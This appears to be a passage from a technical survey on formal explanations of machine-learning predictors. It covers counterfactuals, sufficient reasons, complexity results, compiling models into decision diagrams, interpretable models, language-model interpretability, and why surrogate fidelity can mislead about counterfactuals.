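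### Guarantees that allow exceptions

Since the relevant-feature set often includes nearly every feature, Bassan and colleagues consider a weaker requirement in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For one instance, we fix some features at their values, draw the others at random, and require the output to stay the same with at least a chosen probability. The global version averages this probability over all instances. If every row in the eight-row table is equally likely, the averages for the lender are as follows.

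| Features fixed | Average probability that the decision stays the same |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| Job, or savings | 56.3% |
| Job and savings | 62.5% |
| Guarantor | 81.3% |
| Guarantor and one of the others | 87.5% |
| All three | 100% |

If we ask for at least 60%, "guarantor" and "job and savings" are both minimal, so the answer is no longer unique. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal global sets can then be exponential, as it is for single instances.

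Fixing another feature still never lowers the global average, but for a single instance it can lower the probability of getting the same decision. For example, the decision at (1,1,0) is approval. With nothing fixed, a random applicant is approved 62.5% of the time, but fixing "no guarantor" lowers this to 25%. Releasing features one at a time therefore still finds a minimal set globally, but can fail to find one locally.

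For decision trees with independent features, this makes a minimal global set computable in polynomial time, while the local problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the global problem can be solved in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The local problem stays hard for networks and tree ensembles even with a fixed dataset. However, such a guarantee covers only the rows in the dataset, so it doesn't show how the network treats an unusual applicant who isn't among them.

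### Restricting answers to realistic inputs

Methods that accept only realistic counterfactuals often use a second model to judge which inputs are realistic. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show how much harder this can make the search. In their example, a small decision tree distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1, but recognising whether a picture shows either digit, rather than a cat or random dots, may take a deep network. For both decision trees and linear models, when a network judges realism, the problem of finding the smallest change goes from being in P to being NP-complete, and the problem of finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

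Finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete with just two linear models. Suppose the points system still requires at least 5 points, but a second model classifies any application with more than 5 points as unrealistic. For the applicant at (0,0,0,1), the greedy method picks a job and savings, which give 6 points, so the second model rejects the result. The right answer is savings and a guarantor, which give exactly 5. Because one model sets a minimum and the other a maximum, the search must find changes that give an exact total, which brings back the subset-sum problem.

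This difficulty doesn't arise with two decision trees. We can attach a copy of the realism tree to each leaf of the lender's tree that gives the desired decision, remove any repeated tests, and run the same bottom-up algorithm on the result. The size of the combined tree grows only with the product of the two trees' sizes.

### What solvers can do in practice

If P and NP differ, NP-completeness means that no method is fast on every network, but a particular lender's network may still be easy. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case, and call for closer study of what makes models hard to explain in practice.

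People usually want short explanations, which are easier to search for. With 60 yes/no features, there are only 1,830 ways to change one or two of them, and a computer can try them all, but there are about 75 billion ways to change exactly ten. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) systematically looks for problems that are NP-hard in general but manageable when the explanation is small or the model has limited complexity. Network depth also affects difficulty when explanation size is taken into account. Barceló and colleagues proved, under a standard kind of assumption and with limits on the size of the weights, that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

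A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and behaves as a linear model within each one. The method in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) answers "why not?" by moving from the instance's region to neighbouring regions until it finds one with the other output. If the first region it tries contains a suitable input, the number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In the worst case it has to explore every region, and the number of steps can double with each added neuron.

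Explanations for small networks have been quick to compute. In their work on conjunctive counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues took an average of 0.064 seconds to find a minimal contrastive reason and 0.238 seconds to find a minimal sufficient reason. But their networks had only 24 hidden neurons, and a minimal contrastive reason is not necessarily the smallest one.

Finding counterfactuals is harder for tree ensembles than for single trees, because a change that gains one tree's vote may lose another's. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, looked for counterfactuals that were provably the nearest. Their method relies on trees using numbers only by comparing them with thresholds. If no tree has a threshold between £31,000 and £34,000, all incomes in between are interchangeable, so a solver can choose among a few intervals instead of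 every possible income. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also attributes the success of exact methods on tree ensembles to this structure.

On random forests of 100 trees, each up to five tests deep, the median time to compute an exact counterfactual ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets. When Khouna and colleagues accepted only realistic inputs, the median rose to between 9 and 43 seconds. Without that restriction, only 18% of the counterfactuals on one dataset were realistic. Exact answers are also worth some waiting, because faster approximate methods can suggest changes more than ten times as large as necessary.

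Explanations are still slow to compute for large networks. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) computed sufficient reasons for image classifiers, allowing each pixel to change only by a small amount. The standard approach took 45 minutes per handwritten digit for a network with about 24,600 activations (outputs of hidden units), and more than seven hours per small photograph for one with 230,000. It found no counterfactuals, because every check that failed to prove the output would stay the same ran out of time.

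Their alternative sorts pixels into three groups: those proved safe to vary, those for which it has found a change that reverses the output, and those it could not decide. It lets undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterfactuals easier to find. On the larger network, this reduced the time per photograph to under two hours and produced counterfactuals for an average of 467 pixels. Another 266 remained undecided. The network's weights determine the answer for each of these, but the verifier could not find it within its limit of 60 seconds per check.

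## When a complete explanation can be had

People can use a complete rule only if it is short enough to write down and read. The lender's rule takes one line, but Asher and colleagues warn that an explanation of a predictor over its whole input space may be impossible to compute in practice. The length needed depends on what the predictor does and the form we write the rule in, not on the number of weights in the model, since a network with a million weights can compute the lender's rule.

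### Why most rules have no short description

Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible instances. A rule assigns approval or refusal to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. The number of descriptions of at most 100 bits, or about twelve characters of computer text, is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1. Each describes at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in 2⁹²³ has a description this short. Switching from English to computer code changes which rules have short descriptions, but not the limit on how many do.

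A hundred bits is a strict limit when the whole table takes only 1,024 bits, but the table doubles in length with each extra feature. With 20 features it has over a million entries and would fill about 44 pages. One page holds about 24,000 bits, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the rules on 20 features can be described in that space.

Allowing errors doesn't help much. For any given rule on ten features, fewer than 2⁸³¹ rules agree with it on at least three-quarters of the instances. Together, all descriptions of up to 100 bits can therefore match fewer than 2⁹³² rules with that accuracy, which is less than one in 2⁹² of all rules on ten features.

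Rao (2025) uses the same count in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measuring a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Rao proves that any shorter explanation gives a wrong output for at least one input, and concludes that nothing simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. Here "model" means the function, not the network with all its weights. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so failing to find a short rule doesn't prove that none exists.

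Rao also states that an explanation of a random rule will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs even if it is nearly as long as the table. This is too strong, because a description that lists three-quarters of the rows and answers "refuse" for the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of all inputs.

The counting argument applies to rules picked at random, not to learned predictors. Under a random rule, the decisions for two applicants who differ in one answer are unrelated, whereas a useful predictor has to apply what it learned from past cases to similar new ones. A learned predictor's complexity also has an upper limit. If rerunning the training gives the same predictor, the training program and its data together describe it completely. For 1,000 past applications, each with 60 yes/no answers and a decision, the data take 61,000 bits, while the table would have 2⁶⁰ entries.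 But nobody could read the rule off such a description, so a short description isn't always usable.

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) converted a learned classifier into an exactly equivalent decision diagram, a flow chart whose branches may rejoin. The classifier predicts from 16 votes whether a member of the US House of Representatives is a Republican or a Democrat. A table of its predictions would take one bit for each of the 65,536 possible voting records. The diagram has 630 nodes, and each takes about 24 bits, enough to name a vote and the two nodes that can follow it. That makes about 15,000 bits in total, less than a quarter of the table's length. Fewer than one random rule in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ has a description that short. Even so, few people could take in a flow chart with 630 nodes.

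### What makes a short rule possible

If only five of 60 yes/no features ever affect the output, a table with 32 rows is a complete rule. One can check whether a predictor allows such a table by finding the relevant features and counting them. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell handwritten digits apart. Many pixels near the right and bottom edges, and a block nearer the middle, never affected its output, but the remaining pixels were still far too many for a table.

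A predictor is additive if it assigns points to each feature's value separately and its decision depends only on the total. With 20 features of ten values each, an additive rule needs 200 numbers and a threshold, while a table of every possible input would need 10²⁰ rows. Lender A's rule is additive because it can be written as 1 point for a job, 1 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, with approval for anyone who has at least 2. Lender B's rule uses the same points but requires 3.

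If we can see the scores, we can test whether a given change to one feature always shifts the score by the same amount, whatever the other features are. If we see only decisions, we can look for a set of them that no additive rule could produce. One example is the lender that approves only low earners without debt and high earners with debt. The two approved types include one low earner and one high earner, one with debt and one without. The two refused types do too, so an additive rule would give both pairs the same total score. But the approved pair's total must be at least twice the approval threshold, and the refused pair's must be less than that, so the rule isn't additive. Finding no such contradiction in a sample is evidence of additive structure, but doesn't prove it.

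**Monotone structure.** A rule is monotone if improving an answer never turns an approval into a refusal. We can then describe it by listing the smallest sets of good answers that are enough. Shih and colleagues give the example of a university that considers work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and grades. It admits six of the 16 possible types of applicant, and three conditions cover them all:

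- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, a first application and a pass in the exam;
- a first application, a pass in the exam and good grades.

To test for monotonicity, we look for an applicant who would lose a place by improving one answer. One such applicant disproves it, and an exhaustive check is quick if we have a decision diagram. A monotone rule can still be long. With ten features, we could approve everyone with six or more good answers, refuse everyone with four or fewer, and decide freely about each of the 252 ways to have exactly five. There are therefore at least 2²⁵² monotone rules, so most of them have no 100-bit description either.

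**Shallow depth.** A decision tree that asks at most three yes/no questions has at most eight leaves, however many features the form includes. Every path through a tree contains a sufficient reason for the output at its end. So if an instance has no sufficient reason with fewer than nine features, every equivalent tree must ask at least nine questions about it, and we can know this before building a tree. Shih and colleagues found that in the voting classifier, the shortest sufficient reasons for one Republican's classification contain nine votes, so no tree that asks at most eight questions per path can reproduce the classifier.

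Combining shallow trees can produce a much longer rule. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) trained forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep, which decide by majority vote. They then built a single tree of the smallest possible depth that gave the same output as the forest for every input. The forests had about 51 leaves each, while the equivalent single trees averaged 567. Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced that average to 227.

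**A restricted input region.** Many of those leaves cover inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training examples on one side.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy, forest / pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% / 94.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% / 66.0% |
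| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% / 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% / 75.0% |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0% / 79.0% |

The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training example, and on any other input that falls in the same leaf of the exact tree as a training example. Elsewhere the two may differ. A counterfactual can run into this difference, because altering an instance can move it into a leaf of the exact tree that has no training examples. Running the altered instance through the forest shows whether the pruned tree's output for it is correct.

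Shi and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron on 256 pixels to distinguish 0 from 1, and rounded its weights before converting it into a diagram. The neuron was 98.6% accurate with two digits of precision and about 97.8% accurate with one. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits the conversion ran out of memory in all ten trials. Someone who keeps using the original weights has only an approximate rule, and needs to measure how often the rule and the original neuron disagree. But a lender that uses the rounded weights to make its decisions has an exact rule for its predictor.

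**A suitable vocabulary.** The same rule can be short in one form and enormous in another. Each of the following two rules on 20 yes/no features fits in a sentence.

| Rule | Leaves in the smallest tree | Nodes in a decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if the number of "yes" answers is odd | 1,048,576 | 39 |
| Approve if at least 10 answers are "yes" | 352,716 | 110 |

A tree needs a separate path for each combination of answers it has to distinguish, but a diagram only needs to keep count. New terms can also shorten a rule. "It has six legs" is a short reason for calling a picture a beetle, but a definition of "leg" in terms of pixels would be very long. The definition of each new term therefore counts toward the rule's length, unless the reader can already judge whether the term applies to an altered input.

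### Compiling a predictor into a decision diagram

Compilation turns a trained predictor into a diagram or logical circuit that gives exactly the same outputs. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) introduced a method for compiling naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as a separate piece of evidence. The method takes the features in a fixed order, branches on each one, and merges branches whenever the rest of the rule is the same.

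We can do this by hand for lender A. The rest of the rule is "savings or a guarantor" if the applicant has a job, and "a guarantor" otherwise. If the applicant has a job, we next ask about savings. A "yes" leads to approval, and a "no" leaves "a guarantor". Two branches now have the same remaining rule, so we merge them. The diagram has three nodes, one for each feature, and replaces the table's eight rows.

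Branches can merge even if the evidence so far is different. In the points system from the previous section, a job is worth 3 points, savings 2, a guarantor 2 and an account 1, and approval requires 5. Once only the account is left to check, applicants with 2 points can share a branch with those who have 3, because one more point would not bring either group to 5.

The order of the features can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Suppose a lender has ten pairs of documents and approves anyone who submits both documents from at least one pair. If we ask about one pair at a time, the diagram has 20 nodes. If we ask about the first document of every pair and then all the second ones, it has 2,046, because it needs a separate path for every combination of first documents.

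Shi and colleagues extended compilation to neural networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose units also output 0 or 1. Each unit is then a small yes/no rule. In one of their examples, a unit switches on if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough when C is 0, but both are needed when C is 1. The method compiles each unit this way, then connects the results as the units are connected in the network to form a single circuit.

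| Predictor | Yes/no inputs | Nodes after compilation |
|---|---|---|
| House votes (Shih and colleagues) | 16 | 630 |
| Four Bayesian network classifiers (Zhang and Darwiche) | 22 | 5 to 2,894 |
| Network for digits 0 and 1 (Shi and colleagues) | 256 | 5,900 |
| Two networks for digits 1 and 2 (Shi and colleagues) | 256 | 203 and 1,298 |

The second row comes from Zhang and Darwiche (2026), *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*. The rows use different kinds of diagram and circuit, so the counts are only roughly comparable. All the counts are far smaller than the number of possible inputs, which is about 4 million for 22 features and 2²⁵⁶ for the digit images.

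These figures probably understate the difficulty of compilation, because they come from successful attempts. Zhang and Darwiche allowed four hours for each of 554 problems. Their method finished 492 and left 62 unsolved, while the best earlier method finished 166. The digit networks were also very small, with two filtering layers and a single output. For naive Bayes classifiers with *n* yes/no features, Chan and Darwiche's worst-case bound on the diagram's size is proportional to 2ⁿᐟ², so it doubles with every two extra features.

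#### What becomes easy after compilation

With a compiled diagram, we can quickly find the smallest number of changes that would reverse a decision, count the approved inputs and identify the features that never matter. We can also answer questions about all the counterfactuals at once. For their two networks that tell the digit 1 from 2, Shi and colleagues calculated the average number of pixels that must change to reverse the output, across all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The average was 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other, although their accuracies were close (98.18% and 96.93%). On real test images the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. Individual counterfactuals could suggest such a difference, but could not establish the average over every possible image.

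Zhang and Darwiche also show how to deduce counterfactuals with a chosen foil. Their example classifier assigns patients to disease type 0, 1 or 2 using blood pressure, heart rate and a scan. One patient has high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan, and the classifier returns type 2. Changing the blood pressure to normal is enough to rule out type 2. But if the foil is type 0, at least two results have to change, in one of these ways:

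- a low heart rate and a negative scan;
- a low heart rate and blood pressure that is low or normal;
- normal blood pressure and a negative scan.

Changing only the blood pressure to normal therefore gives type 1, since the result is neither type 2 nor type 0. The compiled rule contains all of this information, so nobody has to query the original classifier again.

Other models can be compiled too. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts random forests into decision graphs, then lists all the shortest ways to reverse a decision. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts neural networks into trees, but a tree can be far longer than a diagram for the same predictor, as the odd-number rule shows.

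Being able to read a rule is different from being able to query it efficiently. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, considered nine tasks, including listing counterfactuals, counting the instances in a class and finding irrelevant features. All nine have efficient methods for decision trees. None has one that works for every decision list, random forest, boosted tree ensemble or neural network, unless P = NP. Yet decision lists are among the easiest rules to read. Their example identifies common hollyhocks:

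1. If the plant has deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, answer yes.
2. Otherwise, if its foliage is not deciduous, answer no.
3. Otherwise, if it has large flowers and a light green stem, answer yes.
4. Otherwise, answer no.

Anyone can apply this list to a plant. But each line takes effect only if all the earlier ones fail, so in a list with hundreds of lines it is hard to see what a change would do. Compilation can therefore be useful even for a rule that people can read.

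### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a predictor that is readable from the start, so that the model itself is the complete rule. A sparse decision tree has few leaves. An additive model has one curve or table of points for each feature, so a person can look up each feature's contribution and add them up.

Vidal and colleagues' results suggest that the usual worry about readable models, that they are less accurate, is not always justified. They chose datasets on which a forest clearly did better than a single tree trained in the standard way, yet their pruned trees were almost exactly as accurate as the forests. On the credit data, a tree with 16 leaves was enough, though standard training hadn't found it. The forests were small, however, and a larger one might have been more accurate than any readable tree.

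*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) trains a neural network structured like the lender's rules, where meeting every condition on any one of several lists is enough. It then converts the trained network into written rules. These were fewer and shorter than the rules from decision trees trained on the same data. They were about as compact as the rules from trees optimised to be small, and performed better. The conversion loses some accuracy because it replaces the network's continuous weights with discrete rules.

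In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive methods with seven standard machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. This is encouraging for lenders and hospitals, whose records often have named features such as income or age. It is little evidence about images or text, where a single pixel or word rarely has a fixed meaning, so a model can't sensibly give it a fixed number of points.

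Marques-Silva questions whether it is worth learning the smallest possible readable models, since the explanations people read off them can be redundant. This is a good objection to using a tree's path as the reason for a decision. It is weaker when the aim is to deduce counterfactuals, because the whole tree still determines the output for every altered instance.

### Large neural networks and language models

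A large language model meets few of the conditions for a short rule. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The model's weights are a complete rule for its output scores, but there are often billions of them. Researchers have instead looked for explanations that cover single prompts, parts of a network or narrow tasks.

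In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose units are easier to interpret, and mapped how those units influenced one another on a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found units representing Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. Replacing these with units for California made the model answer Sacramento. This local explanation covers the model's internal workings as well as its output. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

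*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), changes a standard type of network layer so that each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Standard matrix methods can then find the main patterns a layer responds to without running it on any data. This description is global because the same equation holds for every input to the layer. But it covers one layer at a time, and combining many layers makes the equations much more complicated. The researchers applied the method to image classifiers and small language models.

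**Training with sparse weights.** In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform a simple task, such as closing quoted text in code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Such an explanation is global for its task because it covers many prompts, but it allows some errors and leaves out everything else the model does. The models were also much smaller than leading language models, and the researchers described scaling up the method as an open problem.

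In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Running a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but the researchers used their understanding of the weights to write shorter proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs. This gives a global explanation with a known error limit, because the model can fail to return the largest number on at most a stated share of lists. The proof doesn't identify those lists, so it cannot guarantee any particular counterfactual. Shorter proofs also tended to give weaker guarantees, partly because many small, unexplained errors in the weights add up.

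None of these methods gives a complete rule for a large language model over all its prompts. But a complete rule for a narrow use of the model may be easy to get. Suppose a lender puts ten yes/no answers into a fixed prompt, asks a language model to approve or refuse, and uses settings that always give the same output for the same prompt. There are only 1,024 possible prompts, so an auditor can run them all, record the decisions in a table and compile the table into a diagram. Every counterfactual about those ten answers then follows from the diagram. If the lender rewords the prompt or switches to a new version of the model, the auditor has to build the table again. Adding a free-text box also requires a new table, but it may then be impossible to list every prompt.

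## Working with an approximate rule

When a predictor is too complex for a complete rule to be readable, people often use a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates it. We can deduce counterfactuals from a surrogate in the same five steps as before. These counterfactuals are certain to be true of the surrogate but may be false of the predictor, and we can't tell how often from the usual measure of a surrogate's quality.

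### Fitting a surrogate and measuring fidelity

Fitting a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels come from the predictor instead of from the world:

1. Collect inputs, which can be real records or artificial ones.
2. Run the predictor on each input and record the output.
3. Train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, on these pairs.
4. Compare the two models on inputs that played no part in the training.

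A good surrogate copies the predictor's mistakes too, so if the lender's model wrongly refuses everyone from one town, the surrogate should do the same. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the aim as minimising the surrogate's error plus λ times its complexity. A larger λ gives a shorter rule that disagrees with the predictor more often.

For a classifier, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the predictor agree. If the predictor returns a score, researchers compare its scores with the surrogate's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the predictor's scores that the surrogate reproduces. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root-mean-square difference between the two models' probabilities, measured within a set radius of one instance.

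All these measures are averages, so they depend on which inputs we average over. For global fidelity, the inputs should cover the whole region where people will use the predictor, while for local fidelity they come from a neighbourhood of one instance. Sometimes we can check for exact agreement instead of averaging. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that if the predictor is itself a large decision tree, we can check in polynomial time whether a second tree matches it everywhere, by comparing their leaves.

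Artificial inputs need care because they can describe impossible cases. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical features in census records and found that about 73% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because a capital gain or loss had become negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Resampling from similar real records avoided the problem.

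### Why 98% agreement can leave every counterfactual false

Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly between £10,000 and £60,000. The predictor approves incomes from £35,000 and the surrogate from £34,000. They differ only for the 2% of applicants with incomes between those figures, so the surrogate's fidelity is 98%.

If both models refuse an applicant, the smallest raise that changes the surrogate's decision brings their income to £34,000, so we would tell them, "You would have got the loan with £34,000." But the predictor refuses applicants with £34,000, so the statement is false for every such applicant, whether they earn £12,000 or £33,000.

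If we changed incomes at random, the surrogate would be wrong only one time in fifty. But a search for the smallest change always stops at the surrogate's threshold, where the surrogate and the predictor disagree. Here are the results for some other surrogates of the same predictor.

| Surrogate approves | Agreement | Counterfactual for a refused applicant | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From £34,000 | 98% | "£34,000 would have been enough" | No |
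| From £34,990 | 99.98% | "£34,990 would have been enough" | No, but only £10 short |
| From £36,000 | 98% | "£36,000 would have been enough" | Yes, but £1,000 more than necessary |
| From £35,000 to £50,000 only | 80% | "£35,000 would have been enough" | Yes, and no smaller income would do |

Raising the fidelity from 98% to 99.98% greatly reduces the error, but every counterfactual is still false. The surrogate with the lowest fidelity gives refused applicants the best answer, because it is wrong only about people who earn more than £50,000.

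A surrogate that is a little too strict, like the one with a threshold of £36,000, works for refused applicants but not for approved ones who want to know how far their income could have fallen. It implies that they would have been refused with £35,900, which is false. The £34,000 surrogate correctly implies that £33,900 would have been too little, although a smaller drop would also have lost them the loan.

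### Errors near the boundary

Burger measured how much a surrogate's error varies within a neighbourhood. If we divide the neighbourhood into parts, the overall error is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

where each p is the share of test inputs that fall in a part and each e is the average error there. A part with few test inputs hardly affects the total, even if the surrogate is very inaccurate in it.

The experiment used a small neural network trained on artificial data with two features. Burger chose 50 inputs at the network's decision boundary, where the network gave each class a probability of about one half. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on 3,000 surrounding inputs and tested it on another 4,500.

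| Distance from the chosen input | Share of test inputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 |

The logistic surrogate's error was twice as large close to the chosen inputs as it was overall. Compared with a very poor surrogate that always guesses the neighbourhood's average probability, it reduced the error by an average of 74% over the whole neighbourhood, but by only 26% near the chosen input. At the chosen inputs themselves, its probability was wrong by an average of 0.19, so it was often fairly confident where the network was undecided. These figures come from one simple problem and depend on the size of the neighbourhood, but they show how an average can hide errors where we look for counterfactuals.

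### CLEAR: testing the equation on actual counterfactuals

White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, proposed measuring a surrogate's error at the boundary itself. Their method CLEAR, whose equation was off by 0.04 in the earlier income example, does this for one instance at a time:

1. It changes one feature in small steps, querying the predictor each time, until the predicted class changes. It repeats this for every feature, which gives the actual change needed in each.
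2. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs, labels them with the predictor, and keeps about 200 near the instance, balanced between the classes.
3. It fits a regression equation to these inputs, making the equation match the predictor's output at the instance. The equation can include squares and products of features.
4. It solves the equation for the change in each feature that should be enough to change the class.
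5. It compares these estimates with the actual changes from step 1. The difference is the *counterfactual fidelity error*.

In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose level was 0.537 on a rescaled axis. According to CLEAR's equation, a fall of 0.512 would have changed the prediction, but the search in step 1 had found that a fall of 0.557 was needed, so the error was 0.045. White and d'Avila Garcez count any error below 0.25 as a success, including this one. But the counterfactual is false, like "£34,000 would have been enough", because the network would still have predicted diabetes after a fall of 0.512. CLEAR's score therefore measures how close the estimates are, not how many of the resulting counterfactuals are true.

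The table compares CLEAR with LIME, a popular 2016 method that fits a linear equation around an instance and gives more weight to nearby inputs. It shows the share of estimated changes that were within 0.25 of the actual change.

| Method | Adult income | Iris flowers | Diabetes | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
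| CLEAR, with actual counterfactuals added to the training data | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

LIME was not designed for this task, so its low scores mainly show the risk of reading counterfactuals off its equations. On the credit data, those equations classified more than 94% of the test cases correctly, but only 12% of their estimated changes were accurate enough. CLEAR showed a similar gap in one experiment on the income data. Without the requirement that the equation match the predictor at the instance, its equations classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of the estimated changes were within 0.25. The scores in the last row of the table are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because CLEAR was scored on the same counterfactuals that it had added to its training data.

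Burger's 2026 experiments suggest that LIME's results depend heavily on how it generates inputs. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest's predictions on the income data, once with LIME's own artificial inputs and once with resampled records of similar people. The mean squared error on real records near the instance was 0.017 with LIME's inputs and 0.006 with the resampled records. The two methods of generating inputs differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't identify which difference reduced the error.

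Burger also shuffled the feature values among the resampled records. This barely changed the error, but in 20% of cases a different feature became the most important one in the equation. Two surrogates can therefore be about equally faithful on average but differ in which feature matters most, and so in which change would be enough to alter the prediction.

### Surrogates in 2026

The experiments in *ReasonX* used decision trees with at most three questions per path to imitate a large tree ensemble. The global trees covered the whole dataset, and each local tree covered a neighbourhood of one instance.

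| Dataset | Fidelity, global | Fidelity, local | Instances for which the local tree gave a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 92.1% | 94.6% | 100% |
| South German credit | 76.7% | 95.2% | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 92.1% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Australian credit | 90.5% | 99.1% | 80% |

Local fidelity was higher on four of the five datasets, but the neighbourhoods varied only the continuous features, which were three of the 20 features in the South German data. If the predictor gives every input in a neighbourhood the same output, a surrogate that always returns that output has perfect local fidelity but no boundary from which to deduce a counterfactual.

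Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, found a similar pattern with logical rules. They trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, or whether the person was undecided, and then used a program that learns short rules to imitate ten of these networks. Global fidelity was only 65% to 74%. Local fidelity rose from about 65% in the widest neighbourhoods to 98% in the narrowest, while the average explanation shrank from around 2.5 rules to one. In the narrowest neighbourhoods, nearly all the pairs of recipes could have the same label. The program returned no rule for 5% to 10% of the pairs the researchers tried to explain, and they left these pairs out of the results.

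Language models can now write more accurate global surrogates. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predicted how patients would fare after a stroke. Using only the answers to its queries, it wrote equations that reproduced the models' scores with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an equation of a standard form fitted by an analyst.

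This accuracy required longer equations. The language model's equations had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and Liu and Yang say that a clinician could not read them at a glance. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an average error of 0.27 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), enough to turn a 50% risk into 57%. Liu and Yang did not test counterfactuals, but if a hospital acted on risks above 50%, errors of this size could easily put a patient on the wrong side of that threshold.

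GPT-6 Astra also reported problems with the models, such as sudden jumps in risk at a particular age. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and for 15% they did not find the described behaviour in the model. They suggest having the language model list possible problems and a program check each one before a person reads it. This approach also suits counterfactuals, because a single query can test whether one is true.

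### Checking a surrogate's counterfactuals

An auditor who has a surrogate and can query the predictor can proceed as follows:

1. Sample instances from every region where people will use the surrogate, and check that the two models agree on each one. If they don't, a counterfactual from the surrogate would start from the wrong decision.
2. Deduce the nearest counterfactual for each instance from the surrogate.
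3. Run the predictor on the altered instance. If it doesn't return the foil, the counterfactual is false.
4. If it does, try smaller versions of the same change, to see whether the counterfactual asks for too much.
5. Record the failures by region, for example by leaf of a surrogate tree or by type of applicant.
6. Where failures are common, refine the surrogate or narrow its stated scope, then test it again on new instances.

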